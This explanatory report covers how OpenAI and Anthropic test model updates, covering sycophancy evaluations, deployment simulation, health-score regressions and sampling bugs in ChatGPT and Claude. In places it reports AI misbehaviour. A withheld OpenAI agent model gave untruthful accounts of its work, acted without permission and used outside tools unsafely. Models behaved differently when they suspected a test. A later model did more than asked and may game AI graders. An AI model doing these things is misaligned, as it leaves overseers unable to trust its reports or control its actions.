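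The August card also shows that a company can launch a model with a known weakness. On the difficult test set for forbidden sexual content, 91.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were acceptable, compared with 97.0% of its predecessor's. OpenAI tests the model without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT, and it relied on one of those filters to keep graphic sexual content from users. Flattery is harder to filter than explicit text, which is recognisable on its own, because whether praise is excessive depends on what the user said and whether the idea was any good.

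### Behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, as it already did with safety risks. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and would block a launch based on human judgement or indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. Under that policy, the testers' unease about GPT-4o could have been enough to stop the update. However, OpenAI set no threshold at which a measured decline in one of these areas would automatically stop a release, so someone still has to decide whether it should.

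OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" version and comment on it. Unlike people in an A/B test, these users know they have a new version and can describe what they dislike about it. In April 2025, a comment such as "it praises everything I write" would have been much more useful than a slightly higher rate of thumbs-up. But people who volunteer for early versions are probably more enthusiastic about the product than most users, and some of them may like an enthusiastic model.

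### Testing for sycophancy

The most obvious remedy was to test for sycophancy directly, and OpenAI said it was adding such an evaluation to its launch process. This kind of test gives the model prompts where the agreeable answer is wrong, such as a request to praise a bad plan. A person or another model grades the answers, and the score is the share that agree with the user anyway. The grader has to judge when agreement is deserved, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

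The standard tests often failed to identify the manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only with particular users. A test of factual questions can also miss a model that answers correctly but praises the user extravagantly, which is close to what many people complained about in April 2025.

Since then, OpenAI's published testing has grown most around mental health. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025. OpenAI reports that answers falling short of its standards in mental health conversations dropped by 65–80%. Emotional reliance was still a research topic outside the launch process in April 2025, but the system card of August 2026 includes a test for it. In that test, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy,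 compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a decline OpenAI did not regard as statistically significant. The same card has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it privately, but readers of the card cannot tell whether the new model flattered people more than the old one.

Testers also need a definition of the fault they are looking for. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A new version from October 2026 lists five values, including honesty and transparency, but drops most of the detailed rules about style, according to Tom's Guide. The model should now adapt its tone to each person's preferences. Under these rules, testers can still mark false praise as dishonest, but it will be harder to fail a model for gushing when the user seems to like it.

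### Replaying real conversations

Difficult test prompts can show that a new model handles hard cases worse than the old one, but not how often the problem will occur once millions of people use it. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its own difficult tests do not represent average traffic. In June 2026 its researchers published a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating the real rates before a launch.

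OpenAI takes recent conversations from its service, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts the faults in the new replies. Because the conversations are a sample of what people ask, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the share that users will see. If 30 of 100,000 new replies contain a certain fault, OpenAI would expect to find it in about three of every 10,000 replies after the launch. It can then take the same measurement on live traffic to check the forecast, and few other tests of a language model can be checked so directly.

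The published results are encouraging, though some rest on few cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the replay with two simpler forecasts, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. In 8 of 11 cases, the replay was more accurate than a forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was also more accurate than a forecast based on difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare the two. A method no better than the alternative would be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time, so these counts alone are only moderate evidence.

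The researchers also found that models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in replays as in real use, but more often in traditional evaluations. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), deployment simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could still occur almost 5,000 times a day. To test for rare and very harmful behaviour, a company therefore still needs prompts designed to provoke it.

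A replay might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The flattery was probably far more common than one message in 200,000, so the limit on detecting rare problems would not have mattered. But someone would still have had to look for excessive praise in the new replies, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for it. Reading old and new replies to the same messages side by side might have been enough to turn a vague feeling that something was off into a specific complaint. A replay cannot show how a person would have reacted to the flattery or what the model would have said next, because it inserts one new reply into an exchange that the older model helped to shape. OpenAI's tests with simulated users do continue the conversation, but the users are artificial.

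Replays are harder with coding assistants because a recorded session contains the results of the commands that the old model ran, and a new model may run different ones. OpenAI solved this by simulating the results. By September 2026 the method was part of a major launch, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour from OpenAI's internal use of Codex.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat this testing because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them with academics or independent safety organisations. The companies therefore hold the best evidence about how their models behave, and the public generally has to accept their summary of it.

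### GPT-6 Luna: a regression that OpenAI published and shipped

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The update went to the Free and Go plans and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after using up their allowance of the main model.

OpenAI published an addendum to the model's system card on the same day. According to the news site Infobae (2026), the addendum showed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI showed these errors in a chart and gave no figures in the text. The errors were still less common than in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users had in August.

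The number six probably comes from a method that OpenAI described in August. It used three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, a grading model with web access recorded the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, for six measures in total. If OpenAI used the same method in October, the result is worse than it first appears. Shorter answers usually make fewer claims, so the share of answers with an error should have fallen if the model had been equally accurate in each claim, but it rose.

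The addendum did give figures for HealthBench, a group of tests that grade answers to health questions against written criteria. The August figures below come from the earlier system card. OpenAI's testing methods can change between cards, so that column is only a rough guide.

| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
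| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

A shorter answer tends to meet fewer of the criteria, so brevity alone could explain some of the decline. OpenAI adjusts scores for length. In August it subtracted 2.99 points from the main HealthBench score for every 500 characters that the average answer ran over 2,000, and added points at the same rate for averages under 2,000. Infobae reports that the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If that average belongs to the main test and OpenAI kept its formula, the new version lost about 2.3 fewer points to the correction than the old one and still scored 2.2 points lower. Without the correction, its score would have dropped by about 4.5 points. The health scores therefore seem to have fallen by more than OpenAI would expect from the shorter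 answers alone.

The score on MentalHealthBench, a test about mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Infobae reports that the new version's score had a standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, of about 0.97 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

In April 2025 OpenAI did not know what was wrong with its update. In October 2026 it had measured the drawbacks and published them, which is an improvement, but it gave much less information about the benefit. According to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement included neither sample conversations nor comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Readers cannot judge the update fairly because they know roughly how much accuracy free users lost but not how much flattery was reduced.

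### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that OpenAI withheld

A month before the Luna update, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a task, but it was less truthful with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

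Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when the work becomes difficult. A model trained to overcome obstacles may try to work around a missing permission, while a model trained to ask first may stop too often to be much help. The improvement that made GPT-6.1 Astra more useful could also have caused the fault that kept it from release, but OpenAI has not published an analysis of the cause or the test scores behind its decision.

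In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat both deception and false statements as possible grounds for blocking a launch, yet it withheld Astra and released Luna. The likely damage probably explains much of the difference. A factual error in a chat does harm if the user acts on it. Astra operates software on the user's behalf, so it could delete files or send data to an outside service before anyone could object, and a false report of its actions would make the damage harder to discover.

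The choice of which earlier version to compare against may also have mattered. OpenAI could point out that the new Luna made fewer factual errors than the August model, even though it made more than the version it replaced. That argument is weaker for health questions, because the 29 October version scored below the August model on three of the four HealthBench tests. The largest gap, almost six points, was on the hardest questions. A company that compares each update with a version from several months earlier can accept a series of small declines without recording a regression.

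The comparison is also incomplete because withholding a model does much less harm when users have never had it. Existing Astra users kept GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI continued with other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which it began to release in ChatGPT Work and Codex on 26 October. Delaying the Luna update would have left free users with the flattering answers that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. In its developer guide, OpenAI says the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. It advises developers who want the model to keep working to tell it so, and to have it check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This would fit with OpenAI having made the model more cautious again, though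 the company does not make that connection.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most of the feedback on the launch was negative and that the model often did more than the user had asked for. Sam Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz also thinks that Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is only his impression, but it points to a problem with the tests themselves. OpenAI's check for factual errors uses a language model as the grader, and a company that trains a model to score well with such graders and then tests it with similar ones would be repeating what OpenAI did with thumbs ratings in April 2025.

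## Checking that serving code still computes the same model

Rewriting only a model's serving code, usually to make the model faster or cheaper to run, should leave its answers the same apart from random variation. Faulty serving changes still reached ChatGPT users in February 2024 and Claude users in August 2025, although checking that answers have stayed the same sounds easier than judging whether new weights give better ones. Most of the trouble arose in the calculation that picks the next token.

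### How a server chooses the next token

For each position in a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The server converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For a token with score z at temperature T, softmax divides e^(z/T) by the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens. At a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 87%. At a temperature of zero, the server always takes the token with the highest score.

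Filters then remove unlikely tokens. Anthropic's top-p rule does this with a threshold for combined probability, and top-k keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, such as 50.

Finally, the server draws at random from the tokens that remain. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most modern serving programs use. The program adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so the program picks each token with the correct probability. It generates them from a starting value called a seed, so a server that uses the same seed and computes the same scores will choose the same token.

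### The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing nonsense. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*, one user noticed that replies began normally and then became incoherent. Some mixed English and Spanish with gibberish, and others repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. A user posted a video of ChatGPT answering a simple question with a long, manic essay.

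OpenAI said an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". It traced the bug to inference kernels that gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Serving software often switches between kernels depending on the chip and the amount of work, so one can be faulty while the others work. This fits with Gizmodo's experience on the Wednesday morning, when its own ChatGPT sessions were normal while other users were still complaining, although OpenAI's fix was also spreading by then.

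OpenAI did not identify the optimization, the kernels or the configurations. It did not say how many users got bad replies or what tests the new code had passed. The word "numbers" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the tokens' ID numbers or the probabilities used to choose them.

People outside OpenAI have guessed at the rest. One guess is that the model chose the right tokens but the software looked up the wrong words for them. Neighbouring token numbers often stand for unrelated words, so an off-by-one error could produce nonsense. But a constant error would garble a reply from its first word, and users saw replies that started well. Another guess is that the fault acted like a very high temperature and made unlikely tokens too probable. This better explains why replies got gradually worse, because the model reads its own odd words when it chooses the next ones, but it does not easily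 explain the replies that repeated a single phrase. Wrong scores from a kernel could perhaps cause both the decline and the repetition, which is consistent with OpenAI's wording, but this is also a guess.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic published much more about the faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025. The faults overlapped in time and caused different symptoms on different platforms.

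| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts sent to long-context servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely tokens given a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed), Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 (suspected) | Not published |

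The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to the servers for very long prompts. The share stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the long-prompt servers. Anthropic has not explained why those servers answered short prompts worse, or how much worse. A company that tested each group of servers only on the prompts meant for it could have seen both pass and missed the problem.

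Sticky routing concentrated the damage on fewer users. If Anthropic had misrouted 16% of messages at random, 97% of conversations with 20 messages from the user would have included at least one misrouted message. If every conversation had stayed on the first server it reached, 16% of conversations would have been misrouted throughout and the rest would have been unaffected. Anthropic's description is closer to the second case.

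The foreign characters came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. An optimization meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked questions in English found the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Karvonen and colleagues link the Thai characters to a different bug, which stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, but Anthropic attributes them to the misconfiguration.

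### How Claude lost its most probable token

The remaining fault began with how computers round numbers. A floating-point number stores a limited number of digits and an exponent that sets its size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the 16-bit format bf16 has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits. The 32-bit format fp32 covers the same range but has 23 bits for the digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only 128 values, about 0.002 apart. Probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both become 0.4004 in bf16, while fp32 stores them as different numbers.

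Claude computes its next-token probabilities in bf16, but the part of a TPU that handles this kind of arithmetic works in fp32. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, therefore converts some operations to fp32 to make the program faster. As a result, one step of the calculation can use a more precise version of a probability than the next step does.

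Differences in numerical precision can make the most probable token disappear. Suppose one step finds in fp32 that the highest probability is 0.4010, and the next step, working in bf16, keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010. In bf16 the top token's probability rounds to 0.4004, so the second step discards it. This example is simplified. Anthropic says only that operations running at different precision disagreed about which token had the highest probability, and that this token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

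Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the server should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround. By 11 August 2025 they had traced the problem to the difference in precision, and they then rewrote the sampling code so that the steps would agree. The rewrite also improved the treatment of tokens near the top-p threshold. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

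The postmortem dates the release of this code to 25 August in its summary of the bug and to 26 August in its detailed explanation, and its timeline mentions deployments on both days. The 26th seems more likely for the sampling code, because the misconfiguration that produced Thai characters went out on the 25th.

The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most probable tokens, Claude's TPU code used an approximate top-k operation, which is faster than an exact one. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) explains why exact selection was slow. A fourth-generation TPU can do 274 trillion operations a second when it multiplies matrices, but only 4.3 trillion of other kinds, including the comparisons needed to sort a list. The paper's algorithm avoids most of the sorting by dividing the list into groups, keeping the largest value in each, and sorting only those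 values.

This method can lose a high-ranking value that falls into the same group as a larger one. Using more groups makes this rarer. JAX, the programming library in which Anthropic's engineers often write TPU code, has a default target of finding 95% of the right values on average. According to Chern and colleagues' formula, finding the top 50 tokens at that rate takes about 980 groups. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chip then sorts 980 numbers instead of 100,000. The operation may miss the 40th most probable token, but it should never miss the first, because the largest value overall is also the largest in its group. Anthropic accepted inaccuracies among the least likely tokens because they shouldn't affect the quality of answers.

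But the operation returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The bug appeared or not depending on which other operations ran before or after this one, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so the fault lay in how XLA compiled it for TPUs. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 traffic, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

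While investigating, Anthropic's engineers found that the exact top-k operation was no longer much slower than the approximate one. They switched to it despite a small loss of speed and moved some other steps to fp32. The fix also changed Claude's answers slightly, because a correct top-k operation can include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold.

### What one wrong token does to a reply

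Suppose the filters leave five candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.62, 0.30, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. If a bug drops the first, the other four probabilities scale up to sum to 1, and the second rises from 0.30 to 0.79. A user would rarely notice, because a correct server also picks one of those four tokens 38% of the time.

The damage is greater when the model gives one token almost all the probability, for instance when closing a bracket in code. If the right token has a probability of 0.999 and the runner-up has 0.0005, a correct server picks the runner-up about once in 2,000 times. A server that drops the right token picks the runner-up half the time.

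Long replies are much more likely than short ones to contain an error. If a fault affects one token in 10,000 at random, about 1% of 100-token replies will contain at least one bad token, as will 9.5% of 1,000-token replies and 63% of sessions in which a coding assistant writes 10,000 tokens. Real faults are less evenly spread. The top-k bug depended on batch size, so its errors were probably concentrated in fewer replies, with more errors in each.

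Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token doesn't always spoil the reply. This makes faults harder to detect in tests that score only the final answer.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The obvious way to check new serving code is to send the same prompts to the old and new code and compare the replies. But replies often differ even when nothing has changed, including at temperature zero, where they should match exactly because there is no random draw.

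Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes at once. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. The researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A server's kernels split long sums into pieces differently depending on the batch size, so a user's reply can depend slightly on how busy the server is.

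To measure the effect, the researchers sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the replies diverged from there.

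A server can work properly and still fail a test for identical text. Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draw, while rounding differences arise earlier, in the scores.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of GPU and with different batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, and it was similar across models. This suggests that a company should look for faults mainly at positions where one token has a probability close to 1, because rounding has little effect there and losing that token does the most harm.

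Harmless rounding differences are also hard to distinguish from changes that matter. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites 2025 work in which batch size, the number and type of GPUs, and the choice between bf16 and fp32 all affected how accurately reasoning models answered, even at a temperature of zero. Someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable before a test can flag a change as too large.

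### Comparing new code with a reference

Exact matches are rare, so engineers compare new code with a reference implementation, a version they trust, and check whether the differences are larger than rounding would cause. One approach is to compare probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a very cheap test of this kind in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model a one-letter prompt, "x", and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. For GPT-4.1, these values fluctuated around an average over two weeks, so the researchers collect several responses from each version and compare the averages. To judge whether a difference is real, they shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

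The researchers tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of further training, a far smaller change than the other methods they tried could detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives. The researchers also followed 189 model services from 10 providers for just over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 OpenAI services. They suggest that providers could run the same test on their own systems.

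However, the test would probably not have caught the top-k fault in Claude. It uses probabilities computed from the model's scores before the filters and the random draw, and the fault corrupted the top-k filter. It also checks only the first token of a reply to one short prompt, while the fault appeared at certain batch sizes. A misconfiguration that gave Thai tokens a high probability would have been easier to catch, but only if it affected the few responses in the test.

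Karvonen and colleagues test the whole process, including the filters and the random draw. They run the new code with a known random seed and record the tokens it produces. They then feed the complete reply to the reference, which calculates in one pass the token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. When both versions work properly, more than 98% of tokens match. If a token doesn't match, they add its score to its random number and measure how far the total falls below that of the token the reference would have picked. A token that the reference's filters would have removed counts as an extreme mismatch.

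Storing a model's weights with only 4 bits per number is a common way to save money, and their test could distinguish such a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's intermediate results were stored at lower precision.

They also built a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked one of the highest-ranked tokens at random. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test detected the bug from a modest amount of text. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results depended on the hardware. When the reference pool included different types of GPU, ordinary variation grew so much that the standard test could not detect a bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens. The test detected it when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large mismatches, or when they ran the new code and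 the reference on the same hardware.

A single large mismatch can be better evidence of a bug than a count of all mismatches. Suppose rounding changes 2% of tokens and a bug changes one more in every 10,000. In 30,000 tokens, a tester would expect 600 harmless differences and three caused by the bug. To distinguish the extra differences clearly from chance by counting, the tester would need about 18 million tokens, even if the tester knew the normal rate exactly. But rounding usually swaps two tokens that were almost tied, so if the bug drops a token that the reference gives a probability of 0.999, one such case is already very suspicious.

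Choosing the reference also requires judgement. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares several serving programs with Transformers, a widely used open-source library, on four benchmarks, and records the first token at which their answers diverge. But Transformers can itself behave unusually. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Transformers version differed from the main reference about as much as a version with low-precision intermediate results did, so the researchers left Transformers out of their main comparison. Accepting its behaviour as normal would have made that loss of precision harder to detect.

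A company that runs a model on several kinds of chip can compare their outputs to find errors. The foreign characters and the dropped tokens affected Claude on Anthropic's TPU servers, so a comparison with the same model on Nvidia GPUs could have exposed them. But each extra kind of chip adds configurations to test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three hardware platforms was worth the effect on development speed and customer experience.

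### Tests with a definite right answer

Some faults can be tested for without statistics. A correct approximate top-k operation may leave out a few of the less likely tokens, so its output need not match the exact operation's, but it always includes the most probable token. A test can check for that token, and one failure would be enough to stop a release. Anthropic's hidden bug could make the operation leave it out.

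Software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, pointed to the "apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code. He noted that Anthropic's code for reproducing the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to check them. He also thought the company's planned remedies relied too heavily on general evaluations.

A standard unit test could easily have missed this bug, although Hearn is right that an automatic check of the top token would have required few resources. The test would have passed on an ordinary processor, and perhaps on a TPU if the operation ran alone, because the fault depended on the surrounding operations. To catch the bug, the test would have had to run the complete sampling code on TPUs at the batch sizes Anthropic used in production. Even then, adding the check could have changed how XLA compiled the program and made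 the bug disappear during the test.

The ChatGPT statement suggests the same difficulty. If kernels fail only in certain GPU configurations, a company has to test every configuration that will serve users, or release the code to a few machines of each type and watch them. A canary release defined only by its share of users might not include the faulty configuration.

Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys new code. A simple version of this test is to send English prompts that give no reason to use another language and search the replies for Thai or Chinese characters. A model that is working correctly almost never produces them, so there are few false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 contained such a character, 3,000 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same fault could also insert a wrong English word, which this test would not detect.

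### Testing with whole tasks

Benchmarks can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but they are less sensitive. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. A bug that affects one token in 10,000 would occur in 9.5% of the answers. If it makes a quarter of the otherwise correct ones wrong, the score falls by 1.9 points. Two runs of a working model would typically differ by about 1.8 points, so the company could not tell from one run of each version whether anything was wrong.

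Running the questions 16 times on each version shrinks the typical random difference to about 0.45 points, which makes the fault visible. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives similar advice to companies that serve its open models, whose weights anyone can download. It suggests a quick check of whether the model can call tools correctly, followed by harder tests with several attempts at each question. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each question in a set of competition mathematics problems. The article says that an implementation is probably correct if its scores are similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI also published a basic reference program, not optimized for speed, to make comparison easier.

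Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, chose tests that target particular faults. Its 2026 post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users sent in came from companies running the model with the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's first test therefore checks that a service enforces the right temperature and top-p values. A mathematics test requires long answers because short ones can hide low-precision weights and faults in the server's stored intermediate results. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks for image-processing failures. Moonshot also gives serving companies early access to new models so they can test their systems before the models reach users.

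The complete set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A company can do that for a new model, but it would struggle to repeat it for every routine code change on every type of hardware. Routine changes can still do harm. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August and grew much worse after a routine change on 29 August. Moonshot's task also differs slightly from OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because it checks other companies' copies of its own model. A provider checking its own service can compare token probabilities directly and use far less text.

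### Making the server repeatable

Another way to reduce the noise is to remove its cause. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, built on this work.

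Repeatable output is slower to generate. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version. The company had made little effort to optimize the repeatable version, so the gap may narrow. A provider could use the slower mode only for testing, but it would then be testing different kernels from those that serve its users.

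Willison wrote in August 2025 that a standard set of test cases for serving companies would be easy to create if models were reliably repeatable. This is true when the hardware and kernel code stay the same, for example after a change to routing or to the software around the kernels. But an update meant to make a kernel faster often changes the order of additions, and other chips also add numbers differently. The new replies can then differ from the old ones even though both are correct, so Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary.

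Repeatable kernels would probably have made Anthropic's investigation easier, because a prompt that failed once would have been more likely to fail again. But they would not have prevented the bug. A server can drop the same token every time, and comparing two runs of the faulty code would then show no difference.

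## Changing prompts, defaults and memory around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, Claude Code gave some users worse help even though Anthropic's servers ran the models correctly. The cause was the harness, which prepares the model's input. Comparing token probabilities between old and new serving code would not have detected the problem, because that test gives both versions the same input.

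Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort on 4 March, a fault in clearing old reasoning on 26 March, and a new line in the system prompt on 16 April. Anthropic knowingly gave up some quality for speed when it lowered the effort. The other two losses were mistakes, because a programming error removed the reasoning and Anthropic believed that the prompt line did no harm. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, but not programs that call Anthropic's API directly.

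### Less thinking by default

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Claude Code sends this setting to the API with every request, and users can change it with a command. Some users soon complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, and that it used too much of their allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but answered much sooner on most tasks and avoided the longest waits. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog in the program.

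Anthropic's tests had measured the loss, and the company accepted it, but the tests could not show how much it would matter to programmers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medium effort saves a minute on each of 100 tasks but fails on three hard ones that high effort would have solved. The success rate falls by only three percentage points, but if each failure takes an hour to find and repair, the user loses 180 minutes to failures and saves only 100.

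Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, defended the setting in early April. He called it a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and pointed out that the dialog let people opt out. One user replied that he had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

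To make the setting easier to see, Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thinking on a single message. Most users still stayed on medium, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it, because some may have missed the notices or not connected the setting with their bad results. After more complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and went back to high effort on 7 April.

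Even high effort did not guarantee much thinking. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking by default, in which the model decides how long to think on each turn. In another reply on Hacker News, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had set high effort on every request. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment company's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic's postmortem does not list this among the causes, so the return to high effort may have left some complaints unresolved.

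### Why a long conversation needs a cache

Like Codex, Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request. If each of 100 exchanges adds 2,000 tokens, the finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the server has received 10.1 million tokens in total.

A prompt cache avoids most of that work by storing the results of processing a request and reusing them if the next request begins in exactly the same way. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that a change anywhere in the text forces the server to reprocess everything after it. Claude Code therefore puts the system prompt and tool descriptions first, the project's instructions next and the conversation last. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* reports that the team has accidentally prevented this reuse by putting a precise timestamp in the system prompt and by listing the tools in a varying order.

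Changing the effort level can also break the prompt cache, because on most models each level has a separate cache. A user who noticed poor answers in a long session and raised the effort therefore had to pay for the server to reread the entire conversation.

For subscribers working within their plan's allowance, the server deletes the main conversation's cached results after an hour without requests. If they return after a longer break, the whole history counts against their allowance as if it were new. Cherny gave an extreme example in a Hacker News discussion that 6keZbCECT2uB started. In a conversation with 900,000 tokens, the first message after the break would use up a large part of the user's allowance, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

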